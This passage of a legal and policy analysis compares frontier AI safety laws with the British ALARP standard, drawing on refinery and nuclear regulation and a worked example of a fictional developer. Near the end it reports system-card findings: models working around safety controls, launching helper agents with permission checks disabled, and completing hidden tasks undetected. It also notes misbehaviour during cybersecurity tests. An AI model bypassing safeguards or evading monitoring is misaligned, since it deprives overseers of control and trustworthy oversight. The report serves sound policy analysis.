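A Massachusetts bill of 2025 would have brought back both of SB 1047's standards. State Senator Barry Finegold filed *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) less than four months after Newsom's veto. It required developers to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, and separately prohibited releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also repeated SB 1047's apparent drafting mistake of leaving out cheaply modified copies of a model. In October 2025 a committee replaced it with *Senate No. 2630* (2025), a disclosure bill similar to SB 53, and the new bill went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means.

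In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate put frontier AI provisions into an economic development bill. They contain no duty of care or ban, but their audit requirements go further than Illinois's. An amendment, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the risk. Independent evaluators would assess the models, review the rigor of the developer's methods and state any disagreement with its conclusions.

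| Question | Illinois audit | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer comply with its disclosure duties? | Every year | Every year |
| How much catastrophic risk do its models pose? | Not covered | At least every 120 days |
| Is that much risk acceptable? | Not covered | Not covered |

An evaluator could publish findings that a model was far more dangerous than its developer claimed. However, Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The attorney general or a victim might use them as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

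Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the Illinois model. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared an Illinois audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison overstates the rigor of the Illinois audit, because the auditor tests a developer's safeguards against a standard the developer wrote, while a car inspector applies one set by the state. OpenAI also warned that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The amendment does not make developers wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, though preparing for one every four months would take staff time.

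The House version of the economic development bill has no frontier AI provisions. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since July 30 and still had no agreement in early December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.

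## Why American drafters did not use ALARP

There is no known record of an American legislator considering ALARP for frontier AI and rejecting it. In discussing risk management, the California Assembly privacy committee's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, cited a federal risk framework, the Biden administration's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and principles that AI researchers drew up at Asilomar in 2017, but no British safety law. Anthropic requested more than a dozen changes to the bill in July 2024 without mentioning ALARP. When Calvin explained why the sponsors had switched to reasonable care, he did not compare it with ALARP.

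Any explanation is therefore an inference, and the best evidence comes from oil refining. About ten years before SB 1047, a federal agency urged California to impose ALARP on refineries, and the state adopted a similar standard in different words.

### The Chevron Richmond fire

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) describes how a cloud of flammable vapor engulfed 19 employees and ignited. All escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The board investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules.

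The pipe had thinned because sulfur compounds in hot crude oil corrode steel. Chevron's own specialists knew about the danger and had repeatedly recommended over the previous ten years that every component of the vulnerable pipes be inspected. Staff had also recommended replacing the piping with a more resistant steel. A similar failure caused a fire in the same unit in January 2007. Chevron told the county afterwards that it had upgraded the unit's piping, but it had upgraded only the section that failed and left the 52-inch piece that burst in 2012 in service.

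Chevron had also completed the written hazard analysis that state and federal rules required. Its 2009 analysis did not identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak and listed general safeguards, such as effective maintenance, without checking whether they worked. The rules required refineries to "control" their hazards but did not specify how far to reduce them. State inspectors cited Chevron for several violations after the fire, but not for failing to evaluate its safeguards. SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers in California to describe their safeguards and follow their plans, but not to show that the safeguards are good enough.

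The board wanted California to copy Britain's system for refineries and offshore platforms. A British operator must write a "safety case", a document arguing that it has reduced the risk of a major accident to ALARP. Inspectors challenge the argument, demand changes and visit the site to check that the operator is doing what it wrote. Under that duty, Chevron would have had to replace the vulnerable piping or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the danger.

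The board also thought ALARP would keep up with technology. Don Holmstrom, who directed its western office, called for "an adaptable, rigorously inspected, goal-setting approach" in ISHN's *CSB wants big changes in California's refinery industry regulations*. An inspector who enforces ALARP can require a newly proven safeguard without waiting for a new regulation. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took an average of seven years to issue a major standard between 1981 and 2010, and one took 19 years.

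The presidential commission on the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout had already recommended a similar approach for offshore drilling, as Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"*.

### Objections and a postponed vote

After the Gulf blowout, Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed importing the British system. Hazards, a British workplace safety magazine, quotes her as saying that "secret plans, as the safety cases are, have no place" in American regulation. She wanted the government to require the best available fail-safe technology instead of accepting each company's argument about its own site. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* treats the British model as a form of self-regulation and argues that Congress should give regulators more money and authority.

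The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that American refineries did not publish their hazard analyses either, and that British inspectors test companies' claims. But it conceded that without a competent regulator, a safety case would be "a lifeless document sitting on a shelf", and critics would be right to call the system self-regulation.

Experts also disagreed about whether the system prevents accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, reviewing her paper, replied that published data did not support this. The presidential commission found that offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009. That comparison favors the European systems but cannot isolate the effect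 of ALARP. A 1999 study for HSE found fewer offshore accidents after Britain introduced safety cases, but could not separate their effect from changes in drilling, oil prices and the industry's own safety programs.

The board's members had doubts too. On January 15, 2014, they postponed a vote on the draft report and asked for an expert panel to assess the evidence. Staff advised against a panel, noting that a similar panel after an earlier refinery explosion had cost about $30 million. Some staff had meanwhile gone to Britain with a board member to see the system in operation.

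The members approved the final report unanimously in November. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* (2014) described the report as repeating the call for a safety case system, but the formal request to California was softer and did not mention safety cases. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the request asked the state to improve its existing refinery rules, with the goal of reducing risk to "ALARP or similar".

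### "To the greatest extent feasible"

California's new refinery rule took effect on October 1, 2017. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, a team that includes engineers and at least one operating employee examines each hazard and recommends measures in a fixed order:

1. eliminate the hazard "to the greatest extent feasible", for example by replacing a toxic chemical with a harmless one
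2. reduce any remaining hazard to the greatest extent feasible by changing the process itself, for example by running it at a lower pressure
3. reduce the remaining risk with passive safeguards, such as a wall around a storage tank
4. add active safeguards, such as a pump that shuts off automatically
5. add procedures, such as permits for welding

How much this requires depends on the word "feasible". *PSM Draft Regulation* (2014), an early version, defined it as "capable of being achieved". Read literally, that would have required any physically possible measure, whatever the cost. Under the final definition, a measure is feasible if a refinery can carry it out successfully within a reasonable time, taking into account cost, law, technology, health, safety, the environment and social effects.

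The board's staff had described a proposed county ordinance's standard, "the greatest extent feasible", as "very similar to ALARP", but the two tests can lead to different results. ALARP compares a measure's cost with its benefit, whereas feasibility mainly concerns whether the company can carry it out. Suppose a refinery could spend $30 million to avert $1 million of expected harm. Under ALARP it could probably refuse, because the cost is 30 times the benefit. Under California's rule the measure might still be feasible for a rich company, though the company could argue that the economic factors count against it.

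The definition of "feasible" in California's refinery rule closely follows the one in the state's environmental review rules, *Section 15364* of the California Code of Regulations, and adds only health and safety to the list of factors. In a 1988 environmental case, a California appeals court held that extra expense makes an alternative infeasible only if it is severe enough to make going ahead with the project impractical. If courts read the refinery rule the same way, a refinery could not refuse a measure just because it cost more than it was worth.

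ISHN's *Cal/OSHA OKs tough new refinery safety regulation* quotes Christine Baker, who headed California's Department of Industrial Relations, calling the rule "the most protective regulation in the nation" for refinery workers and their neighbors. But the state left out much of the British system of supervision. Refineries do not have to submit their hazard analyses for review, although the regulator can ask to see them. They audit their own compliance every three years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board nevertheless closed its recommendation in July 2021 as an "acceptable alternative".

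The refiners' trade association had sued in July 2019, alleging that parts of the rule violated state procedure and federal law. The parties settled in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (2025), state officials agreed to propose amendments that keep the phrase "the greatest extent feasible" but direct the review team to choose the measures that "in the team's judgment, are most effective". The team would no longer have to consider measures that other refineries had already adopted, but it would have to explain its decision whenever it analyzed a measure and did not recommend it. This requirement is a small step toward ALARP, under which a company must justify leaving a measure out.

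### Familiar words and missing inspectors

The refinery rule suggests that American officials will accept much of the substance of ALARP but prefer to write it in terms their courts already know. Of the possible reasons for choosing reasonable care over ALARP, only familiarity has direct support from SB 1047's sponsors. Calvin noted that reasonable care was already common in tort law. California judges can consult thousands of decisions on reasonable care, but they would have to start with a British coal mining case to apply gross disproportion.

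This explains the August 2024 draft better than the earlier ones. Those used "reasonable assurance", a term from fields such as auditing and nuclear licensing with little history in negligence law, so the sponsors were evidently willing to try an unfamiliar standard. They may have overlooked ALARP because they had a closer model in the voluntary safety frameworks of leading developers, which Anthropic compared to the bill's protocols.

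Another possible reason is that ALARP needs expert inspectors, and no American state had any for AI. British inspectors visit refineries about once a month, and one lead inspector told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that almost every safety report failed on first submission. The United States has struggled to match this level of scrutiny even in established industries. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010) reported that Britain had one inspector for every three offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had one for every 56.

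SB 1047 already lacked ALARP in February 2024, when it still included a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, so legislators' removal of the division that August cannot explain the omission. ALARP also does not strictly require a specialist regulator. The leading British case was a lawsuit over a miner's death, and the same duty applies to nursing homes and confectionery factories that never write a safety case. An attorney general could enforce ALARP in court much as they would enforce reasonable care. Without inspectors, though, the state would mostly learn about missing safeguards after something had gone wrong, and ALARP would lose much of its advantage over negligence law.

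### The burden of proof and the Benzene decision

A British defendant has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. That rule would face a constitutional challenge in an American criminal case, because prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. States can, however, make defendants prove some defenses. The frontier AI bills rely on civil penalties, and legislators have more freedom to put the burden of proof on defendants in civil cases.

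California has used that freedom before. Proposition 65, which its voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed carcinogens. A business that claims an exposure is too small to need a warning must prove that the exposure poses no significant risk. Legislators working on SB 1047 had also seen the idea applied to AI in the privacy committee's analysis of the bill, which quotes the advocacy group TechEquity, which wanted "the burden of proof" to lie with developers.

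The obstacle to using ALARP was more political than legal. Critics of SB 1047 claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe, and supporters could reply that the bill required no such proof. If the bill had put the burden on developers to show that they had taken every reasonably practicable precaution, the critics' claim would have been partly true, though still exaggerated.

American law contains one famous rejection of a rule much like ALARP. In the 1970s OSHA tried to cut the limit for benzene in workplace air, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence that 10 parts per million endangered workers. But scientists knew of no safe level for a carcinogen, so OSHA's policy was to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve unless industry proved that a higher level was safe.

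The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene decision. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that OSHA had to show a significant risk before it could require any reduction. In his hypothetical examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor to be significant.

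The requirement would matter for AI because so many of the feared disasters are unlikely. Take a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 billion of damage:

1/100,000 × $10 billion = $100,000

Under ALARP, a developer would have to adopt a $50,000 safeguard that removed this risk, because the safeguard costs less than the expected harm. A regulator bound by the Benzene decision might first have to persuade a court that a 1 in 100,000 chance was significant.

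But the decision interpreted a federal workplace statute, so it does not bind a state legislature writing an AI law, and California still adopted its refinery rule. At most, the decision made American lawyers more wary of duties to keep reducing a risk that nobody has shown to be serious.

Federal regulators face a separate hurdle. In *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, Hopkins explains that a 2011 executive order leaves supporters of safety cases to show that the benefits justify the costs, or to explain why the calculation is impossible. Hopkins argued that offshore safety cases could pass this test. State legislators do not have to meet it, though their opponents can still object that supporters have not shown the benefits justify the costs.

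### American duties that resemble ALARP

A year after the Benzene decision, the Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. The industry argued that OSHA had to weigh the costs against the benefits. The Court held instead that "feasible" in the statute meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already decided to put workers' health first, limited only by what industry could achieve. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk from a toxic substance, federal law can therefore require more than ALARP does, because a company cannot escape the limit by proving that compliance costs far more than it is worth.

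OSHA also enforces a "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that regulators typically use such duties after an accident. OSHA must also show that the employer or its industry recognized the hazard and that a practical way to correct it existed. A new kind of AI failure might not count as recognized until it had hurt someone.

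The closest American counterpart to ALARP is ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required the companies it licenses to obey fixed limits on radiation doses and to keep doses as far below those limits as they reasonably can, given the state of technology and the cost of improvements.

Radiation doses are measurable, so regulators can put a price on reducing them. In 1975 the commission told designers of nuclear reactors to value each "person-rem" they avoided at $1,000. A person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. If a $500,000 filter would avoid 100 person-rems, the cost per unit is:

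$500,000 ÷ 100 = $5,000

That is five times the value of the benefit, so the designer could leave out the filter. Under ALARP, the same designer would have to argue that a factor of five was grossly disproportionate. This version of ALARA was therefore closer to Hand's formula than to ALARP.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard. Even so, the standard's long history shows that a duty to keep reducing risk below a legal limit can work in American law. But nuclear regulation has advantages that AI regulation lacks, including licenses, resident inspectors and an agreed unit of exposure.

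### Unsettled practice and pressure from developers

ALARP relies on recognized good practice and, as Anthropic argued in July 2024, AI safety had no settled good practice. A year later, in its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also weighed the danger of acting on limited evidence against the danger of waiting.

The lack of settled industry practice is a serious difficulty, but it does not favor reasonable care over ALARP. A jury deciding whether a developer was careful would also look for industry practice and would find the same gaps. ALARP at least has a procedure for such cases, which is to weigh each possible measure from first principles. The lack of settled practice better explains why SB 53 avoids any substantive standard than why SB 1047 used reasonable care.

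Opposition from developers is a stronger explanation. ALARP is a duty to prevent danger, so the state can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. Anthropic had asked California to restrict that kind of enforcement. By August 2024, legislators were removing most penalties that applied before harm occurred, and adding ALARP would have moved the bill in the opposite direction. Such opposition can continue even after officials adopt a duty. Refiners spent five years in litigation over the refinery rule and won promises of amendments.

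Industry pressure does not explain the first drafts, though, because the sponsors began with a bill that allowed penalties before any harm occurred, and New York's legislature passed such a bill in 2025. Most likely, the drafters started from companies' own safety frameworks and American legal phrases without thinking much about British law. Once the bills met opposition, nobody had a reason to propose a stricter and less familiar standard.

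### Would ALARP suit frontier AI?

The engineers and lawyers who debated safety cases wrote about oil rigs and refineries, but several of their arguments apply to AI. Holmstrom's case for a standard that adapts is stronger for AI than for refineries, because AI changes much faster. A regulation that took seven years to write would be useless for a frontier model.

The Chevron fire also illustrates a problem that disclosure laws do not solve. Suppose a developer's safety researchers recommend a new safeguard and its managers decline to pay for it. The managers would violate SB 53 only if the company's framework had promised the safeguard. Under ALARP they would have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the researchers' recommendation would be evidence against them. But managers might then discourage researchers from putting recommendations in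 writing.

Weil objected that SB 1047 gave a developer little reason to look for better precautions once it had done enough to satisfy the law. ALARP would partly address this objection, because the duty continues after a company has matched its rivals. But a developer that had done everything reasonably practicable would still have complied, even if its model then caused a disaster. Weil prefers strict liability, which would make that developer pay damages.

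The strongest practical objection concerns the numbers. Imagine a $30 million safeguard against a disaster that would cause $10 billion of damage. One expert thinks the safeguard would remove a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster, and another thinks it would remove a 1 in 100,000 chance:

| Chance removed | Expected harm averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | 0.3 |
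| 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | 300 |

The safeguard's cost is easily justified on the first estimate but grossly disproportionate on the second. Accident records might settle such a disagreement about a valve or a pipe, but nobody has them for frontier AI. The British burden of proof would help, because a developer would have to install the safeguard unless it could show that the second estimate was right. That would protect the public, but developers might have to pay for many expensive and useless measures simply because nobody could prove they didn't work.

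Steinzor's objection about secrecy also applies to frontier AI. A developer's full argument that a model is safe would contain details that could help attackers, so much of it would have to stay confidential, and the public would depend on a regulator to judge it. Her alternative, requiring the best available fail-safe technology, is hard to apply because nobody has invented a fail-safe for frontier AI. Leveson worried about confirmation bias in safety cases, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This is a reason to have outsiders try to refute a safety case, and it applies equally to the risk assessments that developers already publish.

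ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk, so a company could adopt every practicable precaution and still run an extremely dangerous operation. British regulators therefore treat some risks as intolerable regardless of the precautions, and HSE has suggested a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public. An American ALARP law for AI would need a similar limit. The bans on unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill would have set roughly such a limit, though without a number.

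## One release decision under each standard

Fennick is an invented AI developer deciding whether to release a new model. It spent $200 million on computing power to train the model, its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and it operates in California and New York, so all the bills compared here would cover it.

Fennick's tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model, acting without supervision, will contribute to a cyberattack on a power grid that does $1 billion of damage. An extra safeguard, which monitors the model's actions and stops suspicious ones, would halve that chance and cost $3 million a year.

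The type of attack matters because the bills list different harms, though they all cover a crime that a model commits on its own. The amount of damage also matters because the threshold in SB 53 is *more than* $1 billion, excluding falls in share prices. This example therefore uses physical damage slightly above $1 billion, rounded down in the sums below.

### The safeguard under Hand's formula and ALARP

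Without the safeguard, the expected loss is:

1/1,000 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The safeguard would halve that, saving $0.5 million a year. It costs six times as much as it saves, so Fennick could leave it out under Hand's formula.

Under ALARP, Fennick may refuse the safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the most Fennick can have to spend is:

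10 × $0.5 million = $5 million a year

The safeguard costs $3 million, so Fennick must install it. (British law uses ALARP to protect people's health and safety, so this calculation imagines an American version that also counts property damage.)

A factor of 10 is at the top of the British range. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, but its nuclear inspectors start from figures it gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These are up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, is vaguer, with a factor that varies "from upwards of 1".

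With a factor of 2, Fennick would have to spend at most $1 million a year, and with a factor of 3, at most $1.5 million, so it could refuse the safeguard in either case. With a factor of 6 it could not. The result therefore depends on whether an inspector regards this as a high risk. Fennick could point out that the danger to any one person is tiny. But HSE also considers how severe a major accident would be, which supports a high factor for a billion-dollar disaster. British courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations count.

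The British test may also change. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". If that meant costs could not exceed benefits, Fennick would have to spend at most $0.5 million, and ALARP would give the same answer as Hand's formula. According to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers chose to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and intended to finalize any changes by the end of 2026.

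Now suppose Fennick estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 100 from its tests. The expected loss is $10 million and the safeguard saves $5 million, more than its $3 million cost. Fennick must install it under Hand's formula, and under ALARP even with the lowest factor.

With a factor of 10, the two tests therefore disagree only when the yearly chance of disaster is between about 1 in 1,667 and 1 in 167. In that range, ALARP requires Fennick to install the safeguard, while Hand's formula requires it only once the chance reaches the upper end.

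ALARP would also put Fennick in a weaker position in a dispute. If the state regulated Fennick like a refinery, the company would have to set out its reasoning in a safety case, and an inspector could demand the safeguard before anything went wrong. In court, Fennick would have to prove that installing the safeguard was not reasonably practicable. British courts can impose unlimited fines for breaking the duty.

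### SB 1047's duty of care

A court applying SB 1047 would probably have begun with an answer close to Hand's. With the risk at 1 in 1,000, Fennick could show that it had tested the model, estimated the risk and found the safeguard too expensive for what it achieved. This evidence would have counted in Fennick's favor, because one of the bill's four considerations was how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed risk.

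Another consideration was how Fennick's safety and security protocol compared with its rivals'. If other leading developers already used this kind of monitoring, the attorney general could have argued that Fennick's protocol was inferior, whatever the calculation showed. At 1 in 100, Fennick would have struggled to defend leaving the safeguard out even if no rival had it.

The California Legislature required a senior officer to assess the "nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms in an annual statement, so the state would probably have learned of Fennick's estimate. The attorney general would then have had to prove in court that Fennick had not taken reasonable care.

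The largest first penalty for a $200 million model would have been $20 million, and only after harm or an imminent threat. If this attack were the only harm in prospect, the expected first penalty would be:

1/1,000 × $20 million = $20,000 a year

That would not persuade anyone to spend $3 million. If Fennick also expected to pay damages for all the harm, the safeguard would reduce its expected bill by $0.5 million a year, the same saving as in Hand's formula. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction before any harm occurred, but a 1 in 1,000 chance is weak evidence that irreparable injury was threatened.

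### The bans on unreasonable risk

SB 1047's ban could prevent Fennick from releasing the model at all. That depends on whether a court weighs the model's risk against its benefits, as federal courts have usually done when interpreting the phrase "unreasonable risk".

If it does, Fennick can probably release the model at a risk of 1 in 1,000, even without the safeguard. The expected damage is $1 million a year, and a leading model is likely to be worth far more than that to its users. The safeguard also costs more than it saves, so the attorney general could not easily argue that Fennick had left an avoidable risk.

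If the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack were 1 in 100, Fennick would need the safeguard, because leaving out a precaution that costs less than it saves is hard to call reasonable. The safeguard would reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 200, or about 5% over ten years. Fennick would then have a good case that it had taken reasonable care over its safeguards, but a judge might still consider a 5% chance of such an attack too high and prohibit the release.

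A judge who relied only on expected costs would probably allow the release, since the remaining expected loss is $5 million a year. The ban would therefore have added most to the duty of care if courts had been willing to call some risks unacceptable even when the expected benefits exceeded the expected losses.

The ban in New York's June 2025 bill used nearly the same words and would probably have led to the same answers. Because the model acts alone in this example, the bill's extra conditions for harm caused by other people would not apply.

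The larger difference from SB 1047 is that New York's attorney general could have sued on the day of release, without waiting for harm. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million, more than three years' spending on the safeguard.

The attorney general would still have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and might not have known about Fennick's estimate. The New York State Senate version required Fennick to keep its test records for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years, but not to send them to the state. It also required no audit or signed statement. The attorney general could demand the safety and security protocol, but the protocol might not contain the test results.

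### SB 53 and the enacted RAISE Act

Under the disclosure laws, Fennick's obligations depend on its own frontier AI framework. Suppose the framework prohibits releasing any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Fennick then can't release this model even with the safeguard, which only reduces the chance to 1 in 2,000. If the framework instead commits Fennick to "safeguards that we judge appropriate", it can probably release the model without the safeguard, and might still be able to if the chance were 1 in 100.

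New York's demand for detail would not prevent this, since Fennick could describe a permissive policy in detail.

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", without saying how likely a material risk must be. Fennick might argue that a 1 in 1,000 risk is too small to be material, but it would still have to explain in its framework how it identifies models that could pose a catastrophic risk.

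Fennick could perhaps call the risk "low" in its transparency report and leave out the 1 in 1,000 figure. The New York State Senate (2026) text requires detail in the framework but, like California's, only summaries in the transparency report. The attorney general could sue if "low" was materially misleading, but would have to show how a reader would understand the word.

If Fennick promised the safeguard in its framework and left it out, the maximum penalties for a first violation in California, New York and, from 2028, Illinois would total $3 million, the same as one year's cost of the safeguard.

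The table compares the results. It assumes a factor of 10 for ALARP, and that courts applying the bans would weigh risks against benefits.

| Question | ALARP | SB 1047's care duty | SB 1047's ban | RAISE Act ban of June 2025 | SB 53 and the enacted RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must Fennick install the safeguard at 1 in 1,000? | Yes | Probably not, unless its rivals have it | Probably not | Probably not | Only if its framework commits it to do so |
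| And at 1 in 100? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the release may be illegal anyway | Yes, and the release may be illegal anyway | Only if its framework commits it to do so |
| What must it document? | Its reasons for rejecting further measures | Protocol, repeatable tests, yearly audit and signed statement | The same as for the care duty | Protocol and repeatable tests | Framework and summaries of its risk assessments |
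| Who judges? | An inspector, then a court | A court | A court | A court | Fennick sets the standard, and a court decides whether it complied |
| Who must prove what? | Fennick, that doing more was not reasonably practicable | The attorney general, that Fennick took too little care | The attorney general, that the risk was unreasonable | The attorney general, that the risk was unreasonable | The attorney general, that Fennick broke its framework or another disclosure duty |
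| When can the state act? | Before harm | Injunction before harm; penalty after harm or an imminent threat | Injunction before harm; penalty after harm or an imminent threat | Before harm | Before harm, once Fennick has violated the law |
| What is the largest penalty? | Unlimited fine in Britain | $20 million, then $60 million, plus damages | $20 million, then $60 million, plus damages | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |

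### Nobody knows the probability

A real developer could not calculate a figure such as 1 in 1,000 because it has no records of earlier AI catastrophes.

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing the risks of frontier AI, argues that missing data is only part of the problem, because many of the risks are "not only unobserved but unanticipated". Analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes inventing detailed disaster scenarios and then independently estimating their likelihood and cost, as an insurance underwriter would. It acknowledges that this would not remove the deeper uncertainty. Even a careful estimate from Fennick would cover only the kinds of attack its staff had thought of.

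Fennick could ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts. In 18 of 24 areas of risk, they saw at least a 10% chance that, if current trends continued, AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, 20 times Fennick's figure, for a harm 100 times as large. But the experts were considering AI as a whole, and nobody knows how much of that risk one company's model would add.

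Estimates from AI models can't settle the matter either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe averaged 10.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Human experts did not converge on a figure. Newer models' estimates were closer together, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because models are trained on much of the same text.

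### What developers report instead

Developers mostly describe what their models can do and rate the danger in words. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concludes that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic says it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

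Capability findings like these give Fennick only part of what it needs to estimate a probability. It would also need to know how many people might try to misuse its model, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. Some developers consider particular attacks more directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Those thresholds still don't measure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

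Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions as "low rather than very low". It had become less certain after disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The rating is useful, but Hand's formula requires a numerical probability. Fennick needs its safeguard under both tests if "low" means 1 in 100, but under neither if it means 1 in 10,000.

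Outsiders may also dispute the ratings. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. A judge or juror reading only the public report would not have some of the material METR saw, because Anthropic did not publish it.

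The September system card does give some precise figures. For example, Anthropic found the model working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. In these cases the model was trying to finish a user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Nobody knows how to convert the frequency of such minor misbehavior into the probability of a catastrophe. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden tasks undetected, so monitoring may miss some misbehavior.

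### Which standards work best without a reliable number

HSE expects companies to repeat a cost-benefit calculation with different assumptions, particularly if they are using it to reject a safeguard. Suppose Fennick thinks that its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and considers 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 equally likely to be correct. The average is:

(0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.0037

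The average is 3.7 in 1,000, nearly four times Fennick's original estimate, because the highest figure raises it much more than the lowest figure lowers it. At that average, the safeguard saves $1.85 million a year. Fennick could still refuse it under Hand's formula, but under ALARP it would have to install the safeguard even with a disproportion factor of 2. Accounting for uncertainty can therefore strengthen the case for a precaution.

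ALARP protects the public best when the probability is unknown, because the company has to prove its case, but the company may pay for useless safeguards. Relying on established good practice, as HSE usually does, avoids the calculation but helps less with a technology this new.

SB 1047's duty of care would have been the most workable of the American standards that let a court judge safety for itself. A court would not need to know the chance of a disaster to decide whether Fennick tested its model rigorously, followed its protocol and took as much care as its rivals. But if the evidence were evenly balanced, the attorney general would lose.

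The bans on unreasonable risk work least well here, because the attorney general has to prove that a risk nobody can measure is too large. They would work mainly in extreme cases, such as when a developer's own executives privately believed that the chance of disaster was 1 in 20. A company that never wrote down an estimate would be harder to sue than one as candid as Fennick.

The disclosure laws can work without an estimate of probability. Fennick could write in its framework that it will install the safeguard if the model succeeds in two of ten simulated attacks on a power grid, and a court could easily check whether it did so. But Fennick could also set the threshold at nine of ten, and no court could require a lower one under these laws.
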